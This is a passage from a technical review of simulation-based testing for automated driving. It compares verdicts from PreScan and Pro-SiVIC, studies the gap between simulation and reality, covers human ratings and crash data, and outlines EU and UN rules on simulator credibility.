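Some differences remained. PreScan's default pedestrian is a man who swings his arms as he runs, while Pro-SiVIC's is a woman who pumps her arms like a sprinter. They also wear different clothes. In Pro-SiVIC, mountains hide the horizon and the road has a narrow dirt shoulder.

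The search used the same five search variables, three fitness functions and time limit in both simulators. The team ran it 40 times in each simulator, and each run returned ten scenarios, for a total of 400 scenarios per simulator.

### Nearly equal totals

All 800 scenarios were critical, meaning they ended in a collision or a near miss. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian, which counts as a safety violation, in 229 of the 400 PreScan scenarios (57 percent) and 236 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios (59 percent).

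Borg and colleagues also compared the two sets of searches by their *hypervolume*, which measures how much of the space of possible fitness values a set of solutions covers. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that search-based testing works in both simulators.

The number of collisions differed more. The car hit the pedestrian in 396 of the PreScan scenarios but in 345 of the Pro-SiVIC ones. The remaining 4 PreScan and 55 Pro-SiVIC scenarios were near misses, and PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in all of them.

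The two simulators produced similar numbers of safety violations, but in different scenarios, so a developer cannot tell from the totals whether the simulators agree about any particular scenario.

### Running each scenario in the other simulator

The team then ran PreScan's 400 scenarios in Pro-SiVIC, and Pro-SiVIC's 400 in PreScan. Each rerun could end in a safety violation, in a critical scenario in which PeVi detected the pedestrian, or in a scenario that was no longer critical:

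| Result in the original simulator | Result in the other simulator | PreScan scenarios rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC scenarios rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violation | Safety violation | 78 | 212 |
| Safety violation | Critical, pedestrian detected | 45 | 0 |
| Safety violation | Not critical | 106 | 24 |
| Critical, pedestrian detected | Safety violation | 38 | 0 |
| Critical, pedestrian detected | Critical, pedestrian detected | 114 | 64 |
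| Critical, pedestrian detected | Not critical | 19 | 100 |

Only 78 of PreScan's 229 safety violations (34 percent) occurred again in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 (90 percent) occurred again in PreScan. If a safety violation counts as a fail and everything else as a pass, the results matched in 211 of PreScan's 400 scenarios (53 percent) and 376 of Pro-SiVIC's 400 (94 percent).

### Agreement beyond chance

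Two simulators can agree by luck. If each failed half of all scenarios at random, they would still give the same verdict about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

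PeVi failed 57.25 percent of PreScan's scenarios in PreScan and 29 percent (78 + 38 = 116 scenarios) in Pro-SiVIC. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, PeVi would fail in both simulators in 0.5725 × 0.29 = 16.6 percent of scenarios and pass in both in 0.4275 × 0.71 = 30.4 percent. Chance agreement would therefore be 47 percent. Observed agreement was 52.75 percent, so kappa is about 0.11. For Pro-SiVIC's scenarios, chance agreement would be 50.5 percent and observed agreement was 94 percent, so kappa is about 0.88.

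For comparison, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) had three people independently classify the same ten studies for *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. Using a version of kappa for several judges, they got 0.79, which they call "substantial agreement". By that standard, the two simulators agree very well on Pro-SiVIC's scenarios and hardly at all on PreScan's.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. Suppose testers drew 1,000 scenarios at random, and the driving system failed 20 in each simulator, 10 of them in both. The simulators would agree on 98 percent of verdicts, because nearly everything passes in both, but kappa would be only 0.49. High agreement on random scenarios can therefore hide the fact that each simulator misses half of the failures found in the other.

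### Why the two directions differ

A scenario should get the same result in a given simulator no matter which simulator it came from. Two equally representative sets of scenarios would therefore have produced about the same agreement in both directions, apart from chance and variation between repeated runs. The gap between 53 and 94 percent must come mostly from the choice of scenarios, because each search selected the ones that looked dangerous in its own simulator.

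Scenarios selected for being dangerous in one simulator tend to include some that are dangerous only because of a peculiarity of that simulator and are harmless in others. When the scenarios were rerun, 125 of PreScan's were no longer critical in Pro-SiVIC, and 124 of Pro-SiVIC's were no longer critical in PreScan.

The verdicts differ so much because the scenarios that became harmless had different original verdicts. Of the 125 from PreScan, 106 had been safety violations, so their verdict changed from fail to pass. Of the 124 from Pro-SiVIC, 100 had already been passes because PeVi had detected the pedestrian, and they remained passes. The 94 percent agreement includes these 100 scenarios, in which the car hit the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC but missed by more than a metre in PreScan. A stricter comparison, which also requires the scenario to be critical in both simulators, gives 192 matches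 out of 400 (48 percent) for PreScan's scenarios and 276 (69 percent) for Pro-SiVIC's.

The two sets of scenarios also differ in PeVi's detections, and this difference is harder to explain. Of PreScan's scenarios, 275 were critical in both simulators, and in 83 of those PeVi detected the pedestrian in one simulator but not the other. Of Pro-SiVIC's scenarios, 276 were critical in both, and PeVi's detections matched in all of them. Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference.

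PeVi failed 441 of the 800 scenarios in PreScan and 352 in Pro-SiVIC, which suggests that PreScan was the stricter simulator. The two disagreed on 213 scenarios, and in 151 of those only PreScan reported a safety violation. These counts do not show how often the simulators would disagree in ordinary traffic, because none of the scenarios was drawn at random from the possible ones. The ten scenarios from one search may also resemble each other, so the scenarios provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

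### Which measurements carried over

Borg and colleagues also compared the three fitness values of each scenario between the two simulators:

| Measurement | Pro-SiVIC scenarios rerun in PreScan | PreScan scenarios rerun in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance from car to pedestrian | Differed by 5 m or more in 59 scenarios (14.8%) | Differed by 4 m or more in 62 scenarios (15.5%) |
| Smallest distance from pedestrian to warning area | Differed by more than 1 m in 52 scenarios (13.0%) | Differed by 1 m or more in 48 scenarios (12.0%) |
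| Smallest time to collision | Differed by more than 3.5 s in 195 scenarios (48.8%) | Differed by 3.5 s or more in 118 scenarios (29.5%) |

The distance to the warning area was the most consistent measurement across the two simulators. This may be partly because the distance is presumably zero once the pedestrian is inside the area, whether the car then hits them or passes a metre away. A hit in one simulator and a near miss in the other would then give the same value.

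Time to collision was the least consistent measure, with differences that were either very small or very large. In the reruns of PreScan's scenarios, it differed by half a second or less in 214. The corresponding count for Pro-SiVIC's scenarios is uncertain because the paper gives both 156 scenarios and 41.3 percent, but 41.3 percent of 400 is 165.

The large differences arise because PeVi records a time to collision of 4 seconds if the sensor does not detect the pedestrian or the pedestrian stays far away throughout. If the sensor detects a pedestrian just before impact in one simulator but never in the other, the two recorded times therefore differ by nearly 4 seconds.

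The sensor appears to have missed pedestrians often. When the team reran Pro-SiVIC's scenarios in PreScan, the time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 of them, but only 124 stopped being critical. In at least 71 scenarios, the pedestrian came dangerously close in both simulators, yet one simulator recorded a time to collision near 4 seconds, most likely because its sensor did not detect a pedestrian right next to the car.

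Borg and colleagues recommend fitness functions that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal parts, such as its sensor models. They expect that a search without time to collision would produce more consistent results, but they did not test this. However, if the sensors in two simulators give different results, a fitness function that ignores them makes the simulators look more alike without making either more accurate. A developer looking for weaknesses in how a system handles poor sensor data would also lose the measurement that is sensitive to them.

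### Different diagnoses

Developers also use test results to find out under what conditions a system fails. Borg and colleagues trained a *decision tree* on each set of 400 scenarios. The tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs to separate the safety violations from the other scenarios.

In PreScan, the car's speed was the main factor. Of the 229 safety violations, 181 happened above 18.92 m/s (68 km/h). Another 45 happened at lower speeds when the pedestrian's direction was more than about 120 degrees, but PeVi worked in some scenarios in this group. In Pro-SiVIC, the tree described most safety violations using only the pedestrian's direction (at least about 100 degrees) and speed (at least 1.17 m/s). The choice of simulator would therefore affect whether an engineer investigated fast driving or the direction in which people cross.

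Only the Pro-SiVIC search returned scenarios in which the car drove slower than 10 m/s. Pro-SiVIC also produced many safety violations at car speeds of 15 to 17 m/s, but PreScan did not.

In both simulators, every scenario that the search returned at 20 m/s (72 km/h) or more was a safety violation. PeVi may still detect some pedestrians at that speed, since the searches kept only scenarios that ended in a collision or near miss. But its poor performance at these speeds is the best-supported weakness in the study, because the finding doesn't depend on the choice of simulator.

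### Pedestrians and cars that move differently

Of the 189 verdicts that changed when the team reran PreScan's scenarios in Pro-SiVIC, 106 changed because the scenario was no longer critical. When the team reran Pro-SiVIC's scenarios in PreScan, all 24 changes had this cause. The distances must have changed in most of these cases. All but 4 of PreScan's 400 scenarios were collisions, so in at least 121 of the 125 that became harmless, the car hit the pedestrian in PreScan and missed by more than a metre in Pro-SiVIC.

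Tyre and brake modelling is an unlikely cause of the differences. PeVi only displays a warning, so the car does not brake or swerve, and the street was straight. The test therefore barely used the parts of a vehicle model that matter near the limit of grip. The two simulators' results might differ more when testing a system that brakes.

The pedestrians are a more likely cause. If one simulator starts a pedestrian at 5 m/s immediately and the other accelerates them steadily to that speed over half a second, the slower starter stays 1.25 m behind for the rest of the run, enough to turn a hit into a clear miss. A 5-degree error in direction has a similar effect, putting the pedestrian 1.3 m to one side after 15 m. The team had to convert positions, angles and speeds between the two simulators' conventions, which could have introduced such an error, although there is no evidence that it did.

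Checking that every road user follows the same path in both simulators before comparing test results would be a simple way to separate differences in motion from differences in sensing. *SimFusion*, which combines simulators that need little computing power with ones that need more, did this for pedestrians in one of its set-ups.

### Sensors from different libraries

The other 83 changed verdicts came from differences in PeVi's detections. In 45 scenarios, PeVi missed the pedestrian in PreScan but detected them in Pro-SiVIC, and in the other 38 it detected the pedestrian only in PreScan.

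Each simulator has its own library of ready-made sensors. Borg and colleagues configured these to match as closely as possible, but could not control how each product models the camera's optics or how strongly a pedestrian reflects radar. The pedestrians in the two simulators also looked and moved differently, which could affect the camera component. Since the team did not change one factor at a time, we cannot tell from the results how much each contributed.

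Running the same scenarios with ground-truth perception would have helped narrow down why the simulators disagreed. If both had given PeVi exact positions and times to collision, any remaining disagreement would have had to come from motion, timing or the camera component.

### The link between the simulator and the system

The two simulators also exchanged data with PeVi in different ways. PreScan does its calculations in Simulink, and PeVi is a Simulink model, so they could exchange data synchronously by reading and writing shared variables in the same workspace, one step at a time.

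Pro-SiVIC, which does not use Simulink internally, sent its data through the Data Distribution Service, a messaging standard in which components publish data and others subscribe to it. The link was asynchronous, so Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds whether or not PeVi was ready. Simulink was too slow to keep up and missed about every fifth message, so some readings came 80 milliseconds apart.

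A missed message can change a verdict when the margin is small. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s passes 0.8 m to the side of a pedestrian. With a reading every 40 milliseconds, the closest reading is at most 0.4 m before or after the pedestrian, so the recorded distance is at most 0.89 m and the scenario counts as a near miss. If a missed message leaves 80 milliseconds between readings, the closest one can be 0.8 m away along the road. The recorded distance can then reach 1.13 m, at which the scenario no longer counts as a near miss by distance alone.

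To correct for lost messages, Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent fitness values. This works well if messages go missing at random, because the message with the smallest distance then arrives in 80 percent of runs and has an over 99 percent chance of arriving in more than half of the 20 runs. Repeating the run would not help if the same message went missing every time. The team found that the lost messages carried nearly the same information as neighbouring ones and concluded that the loss did not affect the results.

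The largest differences between the simulators support this conclusion. For timing alone to change the smallest distance by 4 m, a pedestrian moving at 5 m/s would have to be about 0.8 seconds, or twenty messages, early or late. One missing message cannot explain a difference that large.

However, repeated runs cannot remove a delay that occurs every time. If a message always takes longer to arrive than a shared variable, PeVi reacts later in all 20 runs. *OSC2Runner* (2026), a tool for running scenarios in CARLA, addresses this kind of problem. Its developers argue that simulator delays, or poor handling of asynchronous events, invalidate a test's intended settings.

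The choice of link is part of the test set-up, so another team could get different results from the same Pro-SiVIC. A faster computer might have received every message. A synchronous link is not necessarily more realistic, because sensor data also take time to reach the software in a real car.

### Agreement within one label

PreScan and Pro-SiVIC gave different verdicts on nearly half of PreScan's scenarios, although both are labelled "physics-based", the street was almost empty, and the system under test was the same. The label therefore does not guarantee matching verdicts. Borg and colleagues have no reason to expect the differences to disappear in more complex scenes, but they warn that the differences could be larger or smaller with other simulators, such as CARLA.

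They advise relying mainly on results that appear in more than one simulator. They argue that a system whose performance does not carry over to another simulator is unlikely to perform the same way on a real road. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, which reports lane-keeping tests in several simulators, also recommends checking failures in a second one. But a failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real if that simulator is more accurate in that respect. Their experiment did not include a real car, so it could not determine which of the two simulators was right.

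### The missing comparison between the labels

Nobody seems to have published a test that runs one driving system through the same scenarios in PreScan and in CARLA or BeamNG, which would be the most direct comparison of physics-based and game-engine simulators. Kaur and colleagues compare PreScan, CARLA and SVL, but they check each against a list of requirements instead of running the same test in all three.

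Comparisons between two simulators are rare. Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving, and only 14 of them used an entirely simulated reference for comparison. CARLA appeared in 45 studies and the engineering tool CarMaker in 16, while PreScan, Pro-SiVIC and BeamNG each appeared in fewer than five.

*A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing of automated driving* (2021) describes the closest experiment, which used CARLA and CarMaker to run the same intersection scenario ten times in each of three set-ups. An external driving function, F1, apparently ran in both simulators, while CARLA's own simple driving agent, F2, ran only in CARLA.

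The team compared the path of each run with the path of the first run in the same set-up by *dynamic time warping*. This method matches each point on one path to a nearby point on the other, allowing either to pause or hurry, and adds up the distances:

$$D = \min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}\lVert p_i - q_j\rVert$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_j$ are positions on the two paths, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing them in order. The team accepted a total of up to 10 m, which is an average of 5 mm per step for a run of 2,000 steps.

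In CarMaker, all of F1's runs stayed within the limit but still varied. In CARLA, F1 once left its course and drove in a circle at the intersection, which gave a total of more than 5,000 m. CARLA's own agent had a total of about 1 m in every run, so CARLA could produce fairly repeatable results with a different driving function.

The other car in the scenario behaved differently in the two simulators, so this result is not clear evidence that the engineering tool is better. In CarMaker, the car followed a fixed path and behaved identically in every run. In CARLA, it reacted to the ego vehicle, so any change in F1's driving also changed the traffic around it. The team also suspects that F1 itself or its connection to the simulators contributed to the result.

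The experiment also compares each simulator only with itself. The results don't include the distance between F1's path in CARLA and its path in CarMaker, or any verdicts to compare. Dynamic time warping would be a poor way to compare the two simulators anyway, because it largely ignores timing. If a car took the same path half a second later, the total distance would be close to zero, even though half a second can determine whether the car hits a pedestrian.

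### Why sharing a scenario file is not enough

A comparison between PreScan and CARLA is easier to set up now than in 2020. PreScan supports the OpenSCENARIO format, and Siemens has announced support for version 2.0, according to *All You Need for Object Detection*. OSC2Runner adds support for the 2.x versions to CARLA. In principle, a team could write one scenario and run it in both simulators.

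But the same file can still produce different traffic. *Automatic Traffic Scenario Conversion from OpenSCENARIO to CommonRoad* (2023) points out that OpenSCENARIO does not include driver or vehicle models, so each simulator supplies its own. The result also depends on the control strategies and the computer, so nobody can tell exactly what a scenario will look like without running it. Version 2 may increase the differences because it leaves more for each simulator to fill in. It describes what road users intend to do, whereas version 1 describes a sequence of events.

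Weather settings have a similar problem. The French research project PRISSMA recreated a fog chamber in a commercial simulator to test pedestrian detection. The simulator's own fog barely thickened with distance, so the team added motionless smoke and adjusted it until it looked acceptable. A scenario file that specifies fog could therefore produce very different images in two simulators, even if both follow it. PRISSMA asks testers to check that a test is repeatable in one tool and gives the same result in another.

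Even a careful comparison of PreScan with CARLA would not show whether the labels "physics-based" and "game-engine" matter. If the two disagreed on 40 percent of scenarios, the reason could be the difference in label or just that they are different products, as with PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Researchers would need at least two simulators of each kind to check whether those with the same label agree more often than those with different ones. They would also need scenarios drawn at random, or an equal number from a search in each simulator, so that one simulator's peculiarities do not bias the result.

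SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians, would suit such a test. The Swedish research institute RISE released it for use in Pro-SiVIC, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) recommends that others move it to different simulators. It detects objects by radar and recognises pedestrians with a neural network. Unlike PeVi, SMIRK brakes the car, so the test would also cover the vehicle models. However, its network was trained on simulated images, so it might do worse in CARLA only because the images there are unfamiliar. Researchers could isolate this effect by rerunning each scenario with exact pedestrian positions in place of the network's output.

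## How simulated results compare with real driving and human judgement

Two simulators can produce the same result and both be wrong, so testers also have to compare simulated results with evidence from outside the simulators. Researchers have used results from a real vehicle on a track, the opinions of people who watched the tests, and reports of actual crashes.

### Precision and accuracy

*Precision* is how closely repeated results match each other, and *accuracy* is how closely they match the true value. If a real car stops in $d$ metres, a simulator's result in run $i$ is:

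$$\hat d_i = d + b + \varepsilon_i$$

The *bias* $b$ is the same in every run, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation with mean zero. Averaging over many runs shrinks the random part but not the bias.

If the friction coefficient is 0.9 in the simulator and 0.7 on the road, the simulated stopping distance from 20 m/s is 6.4 m too short, and averaging more runs does not correct this bias. A second simulator with the same friction value would agree with the first and have the same bias.

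Simulators often share parts, as SVL and CARLA did with PhysX, and this can make them agree more often while making their agreed verdicts less reliable. Suppose two simulators each give the wrong verdict in 10 percent of scenarios. If their errors are independent, they agree in 82 percent of scenarios, and about 1 percent of the agreed verdicts are wrong. If half of each simulator's errors come from a shared part, they agree in 91 percent of scenarios, but about 6 percent of the agreed verdicts are wrong. Methods that combine the verdicts of two simulators, known as *digital siblings*, should therefore work best when the two have little in common.

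### The same drive in simulation and reality

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* ran the same driving software in simulation and in a real vehicle, with two mixed set-ups in between. The vehicle was a Donkey Car, a small open-source model car, with a camera and a depth sensor that served as a lidar. The simulator ran on Unity and moved the car with PhysX, as SVL did. The team used four set-ups:

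- *software-in-the-loop*: a simulated car drives on simulated sensor data
- *vehicle-in-the-loop*: the real car drives on the real track, but the driving system receives simulated sensor data
- *mixed reality*: the real car drives on real sensor data, into which a computer inserts simulated obstacles
- *real world*: the real car drives on real sensor data, among real obstacles

A motion-capture system tracked the real car 100 times a second, with an error of less than a millimetre.

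The team tested two driving systems. The first was a neural network that steers directly from camera images, trained on about 180,000 real images from one laboratory room. The second was a modular system that finds obstacles in lidar data, plans a path around them and follows it. Both drove an easy course in that room, with obstacles on the straights, and a hard course with one obstacle in a bend and another just after it. They also drove on a track in a different room with a busier background.

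The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving the track or hitting an obstacle:

| Test | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
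| Lidar system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar system, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation overstated failures on the hard course and understated them in the new room. On the hard course, the camera network failed every simulated run but no real ones. In the new room, it passed every simulated run but failed every real one, probably because the simulated scenery did not reproduce the unfamiliar background. Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as the real world in every row.

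The number of runs is small. If the lidar system's four failures on the hard course had been spread at random over the 16 simulated and real runs, all four would have been in simulation, or all four in real driving, about 8 percent of the time. A result like the camera network's on that course would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

The team also measured how far the car's path differed from its path in the real world, using the *Fréchet distance*:

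$$F(P,Q) = \min_{\alpha,\beta}\,\max_{t}\,\lVert P(\alpha(t)) - Q(\beta(t))\rVert$$

Two points move along the paths $P$ and $Q$ from start to finish without turning back, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe their progress. The Fréchet distance is the largest gap between the points when they move in the way that keeps that gap as small as possible. Dynamic time warping adds up all the gaps, but the Fréchet distance depends only on the largest one, so a single bad swerve can determine it. The whole track measured 4 by 4 m, and the camera network's Fréchet distance on the hard course was 3.25 m in pure simulation, 3.55 m with the real car in the loop and 0.30 m in mixed reality.

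### Faults in seeing and faults in moving

The lidar system failed half of its real runs. To find out why, the team gave it the exact positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight real and all eight simulated runs, and the path difference between simulation and reality fell from 1.37 to 0.25 m. The failures therefore came from perception, so a test with ground-truth perception would have missed them.

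The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. The team sent both cars identical throttle, steering and brake commands and compared their responses:

| Response to the same commands | Real car | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 2.87 m | 3.74 m |
| Turning radius to the left | 1.79 m | 0.98 m |
| Turning radius to the right | 1.14 m | 0.98 m |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.16 m |

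The simulated car turned equally tightly in both directions, but the real car turned less tightly to the left than to the right. The developers may have set the simulator's steering from right turns only, since it was nearly correct for those. The study also reports that the simulated car had a lower average speed than the real one but travelled farther in the same three seconds, which is hard to reconcile.

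Nearly all of these differences disappeared with the real car in the loop, as expected, because the same physical car produced both sets of measurements. Its braking distance still differed by 5 cm between the two set-ups, more than the simulated car's 2 cm error, so the braking test is too coarse to judge the simulator.

The errors in turning and distance were large, yet the simulated car stayed close to the real path once the lidar system had the obstacles' positions. The likely reason is that the controller compares the car's position with the planned path many times a second and corrects the steering. These corrections can compensate for a car that turns too sharply, but not for an obstacle that the system has not detected.

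The team also compared the sensor data directly. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. Most of a mixed-reality image comes from the real camera, so a high score is unsurprising. The average lidar error was 11 cm in simulation and 4 cm in mixed reality.

In mixed reality, inserted obstacles don't always line up with the real ones they stand for. An obstacle inserted 1.2 m ahead of the car overlapped the real one by 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. With two obstacles 1.6 m away and off to the sides, the overlap was only 0.29. Mixed reality also needs a physical car and a track, so a team can't run thousands of such tests overnight.

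The team concludes that errors in perception mattered more than errors in the car's motion. That may hold only for gentle driving. At 0.6 m/s on a circle with a radius of 1 m, the sideways acceleration is about 0.4 m/s², a small fraction of what ordinary tyres can provide. Differences between vehicle models can change a test's result near the limit of grip, but the experiment never took the car there. The simulator's fairly simple graphics may also have exaggerated the perception errors. The researchers expect similar problems in full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree.

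### How people judge the same tests

Even if a simulator reproduced real driving exactly, the test verdict could still be a poor measure of safety. Many lane-keeping studies count a test as failed only if the car leaves its lane. Birchler and colleagues found questionable passes under this rule, in which the car stayed in its lane but drove dangerously. In a BeamNG test, it ignored a speed bump and headed towards solid posts at 50 km/h. In a CARLA test, it drove through a red light.

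The team then asked 50 people to rate the safety of such tests from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). Each participant watched BeamNG tests on a screen, then through a virtual-reality headset, first from outside the car and then from the driver's seat. They went through the same sequence in CARLA. In each view, they saw a warm-up test, a road without obstacles and a road with obstacles. Finally, they could control the car's speed in CARLA with a keyboard while the software steered.

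People generally agreed with the lane rule and rated passed tests as safer than failed ones. Obstacles made no significant difference to their ratings when the car stayed in its lane, but when it left the lane, people rated the test as much less safe if there were obstacles. The lane rule misses this difference because it counts drifting onto an empty verge and drifting into a parked truck equally as failures. A fitness function that measured the severity of a failure would come closer to people's ratings.

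The ratings also depended on how much control participants had. They felt safer when they could control the car's speed, even though they could not steer it away from a collision. The headset made no significant difference. A team that uses human judges would have to give them all the same amount of control for their ratings to be comparable.

The results compare average ratings between groups of tests, but do not give the share of tests in which people and the rule disagreed. The statistical tests also treat the ratings as independent, although each participant gave many, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest. Most participants came from academic computer science.

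### What people find realistic

The participants also explained what made each simulator seem realistic or unrealistic. The researchers sorted 100 of these comments into categories, and some comments fell into more than one:

| Subject of the comment | Made it more realistic | Made it less realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of cars, scenery and weather | 32 | 14 |
| Physical movement and crashes | 16 | 11 |
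| Position, size and number of objects | 11 | 14 |
| Sense of being in the scene | 16 | 2 |
| Shape and surface of the road | 9 | 5 |
| Traffic rules and sensible driving | 4 | 6 |

Participants commented most often on appearance. One complained about the grass and the horizon in BeamNG, while another praised how the car broke apart and smoked after a crash. In CARLA, participants liked the lighting and the detailed surroundings. Only object placement and traffic behaviour, which better graphics would not fix, drew more complaints than praise.

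Participants aged 18 to 30 rated the simulations 17 percent more realistic than older participants did, which suggests that judgements of realism depend partly on the viewer. The study can't be used to rank the two simulators, because everyone saw BeamNG first, on a flat map, and then CARLA, in a town.

These comments measure realism but provide little evidence of fidelity, because nobody watching a simulation can see that its tyres have too much grip or that its brakes respond a tenth of a second too early. The comments are more useful for finding faults in a scenario, such as a car that ignores a stop sign, than for checking a simulator's physics.

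### Simulated crashes and reported crashes

Search-based testing produces many simulated crashes, which may or may not resemble those on real roads. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, compares simulated collisions with real ones. The simulated set has 1,049 usable collisions from DeepScenario, a public dataset built by searching for situations that made Apollo crash in SVL. The real set comes from reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days of a collision involving one of their automated test cars. Of 603 reports, the team excluded 67 early ones that were hard to read and 254 in which a person was driving, leaving 282.

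The team described each collision by five labels: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. The two sets differed widely:

| Share of collisions | California reports | Apollo in SVL |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Car hits pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The search used sun and rain equally often, as it did day and night, so its shares reflect how the developers set it up. They also show that rain and darkness made hardly any difference to how often Apollo crashed in SVL. The simulated rain may have had little effect on the sensors and tyres, or the crashes may have had causes unrelated to weather.

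The California figures are hard to interpret too, because the companies did not publish how much they drove in each kind of weather. If 5 percent of their miles were in rain, rain made no difference to the crash rate, but if only 1 percent were, rain raised the rate about fivefold. The low share of pedestrian collisions is also hard to interpret, because it depends on where and when the companies tested.

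Song and colleagues also measured how similar individual collisions were. They turned the labels of each collision into a row of zeros and ones, in which two collisions that differ in $k$ labels are this far apart:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{2k}$$

They then reduced each row to six numbers, which shortens the distances somewhat. Of the 24 label combinations in the simulated set, 17 also occurred in the California reports. The other seven were closer to a real collision than some real collisions were to each other. The team concludes that the simulated collisions are similar to real ones.

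This is a weak test of similarity. The SVL runs had two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six types of collision, and the search found all 24 possible combinations. Given enough runs, a search that caused collisions in any way would also have found them all. The labels leave out speed, distance, road layout and what each driver was doing, so two collisions counted as similar could have happened in very different ways.

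The team could not replay the collisions, because the volunteers' substitute for the cloud service LG had shut down did not support the version of SVL that DeepScenario had used. They had to redraw the collisions from records of each vehicle's position every half second. In 122 of the redrawn collisions, the vehicles never touched, because the impact fell between two records or after the last one.

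DeepScenario's first author told the team that SVL also could not produce snow or roadworks, and that it sometimes threw a vehicle into the air after a collision. The real reports also included 11 collisions of other types, which can involve bicycles or animals. The search produced none of these because its scenarios contained only vehicles and pedestrians.

The comparison combines the effects of the driving system, the search, the simulator and the companies' test schedules, so it cannot show how accurate SVL was. Rebuilding individual real crashes in the simulator and running the same driving software would test its accuracy more directly. Song and colleagues mention a method that accepts a simulation model only if its error, measured against proving-ground tests, stays within a set tolerance.

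### What regulators require

Manufacturers who want to use simulation as evidence of safety have to convince an authority that the results are credible. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its third annex covers the credibility of the *virtual toolchain* (the simulator and the programs that work with it). It lists five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces the target data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what skills its users need, and whether it suits its purpose.

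The rules on credibility remain in force unchanged. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of the annex in March 2026 and added requirements for automated valet parking.

According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, manufacturers must also estimate how uncertain their simulated results are. They have to cover several sources of uncertainty:

- input data, for example by repeating a measurement several times
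- parameters that they can't determine exactly, which they must describe by a distribution or a confidence interval
- the structure of the model, by comparing the results of different modelling approaches where possible

They should also try to separate random variation, such as day-to-day changes in a road's grip, from gaps in knowledge, such as the properties of a tyre that nobody has measured. They can only estimate the variation, but they could reduce the gaps.

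The friction coefficient shows why such a range is useful. Suppose a manufacturer measures it as 0.80, with a likely range of 0.75 to 0.85. A car braking from 20 m/s then stops in 25.5 m, with a range of 24.0 to 27.2 m. If a pedestrian is standing 25 m ahead, a single simulated run at 0.80 fails, but the car would stop in time if the coefficient were 0.85. Reporting only the single run hides how close the result was.

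The manufacturer must put all this evidence into a "simulation handbook" and keep it up to date while it uses the simulation. The authority can check the documents, run its own physical tests, or do both. The EU's Joint Research Centre has added an appendix of technical guidance on toolchain credibility to its interpretation of the regulation (JRC).

UN Regulation No. 171 on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, follows the same approach and has an annex of credibility principles for virtual toolchains.

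The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for fully automated vehicles on June 24, 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026) records that the EU, the United States, China, Japan and eight other parties voted for No. 26, and nobody voted against it. No. 185 falls under a treaty that gives countries six months to object to a new regulation, so it had not yet taken effect in early December 2026. No. 26 falls under a different treaty, which requires each country to bring the rules into its own law.

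The new rules require manufacturers to combine virtual tests with tests on tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that all test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely less on fixed test methods and pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case for the system's safety, and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

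Neither the EU nor the UN rules favour physics-based simulators over game engines. Manufacturers using PreScan or CARLA would have to answer the same questions with measurements. The EU's request to compare different modelling approaches also gives manufacturers a reason to test in a second simulator, though agreement between the two simulators would not replace a comparison with a real car.

The rules do not specify how accurate a simulator has to be. The manufacturer proposes what accuracy is good enough for its purpose, and the authority decides whether to accept it, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same simulator. UN experts are drafting guidance to make such decisions more consistent, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). They also plan at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts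 due by January 2029.

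## What a test costs and how simulators are combined

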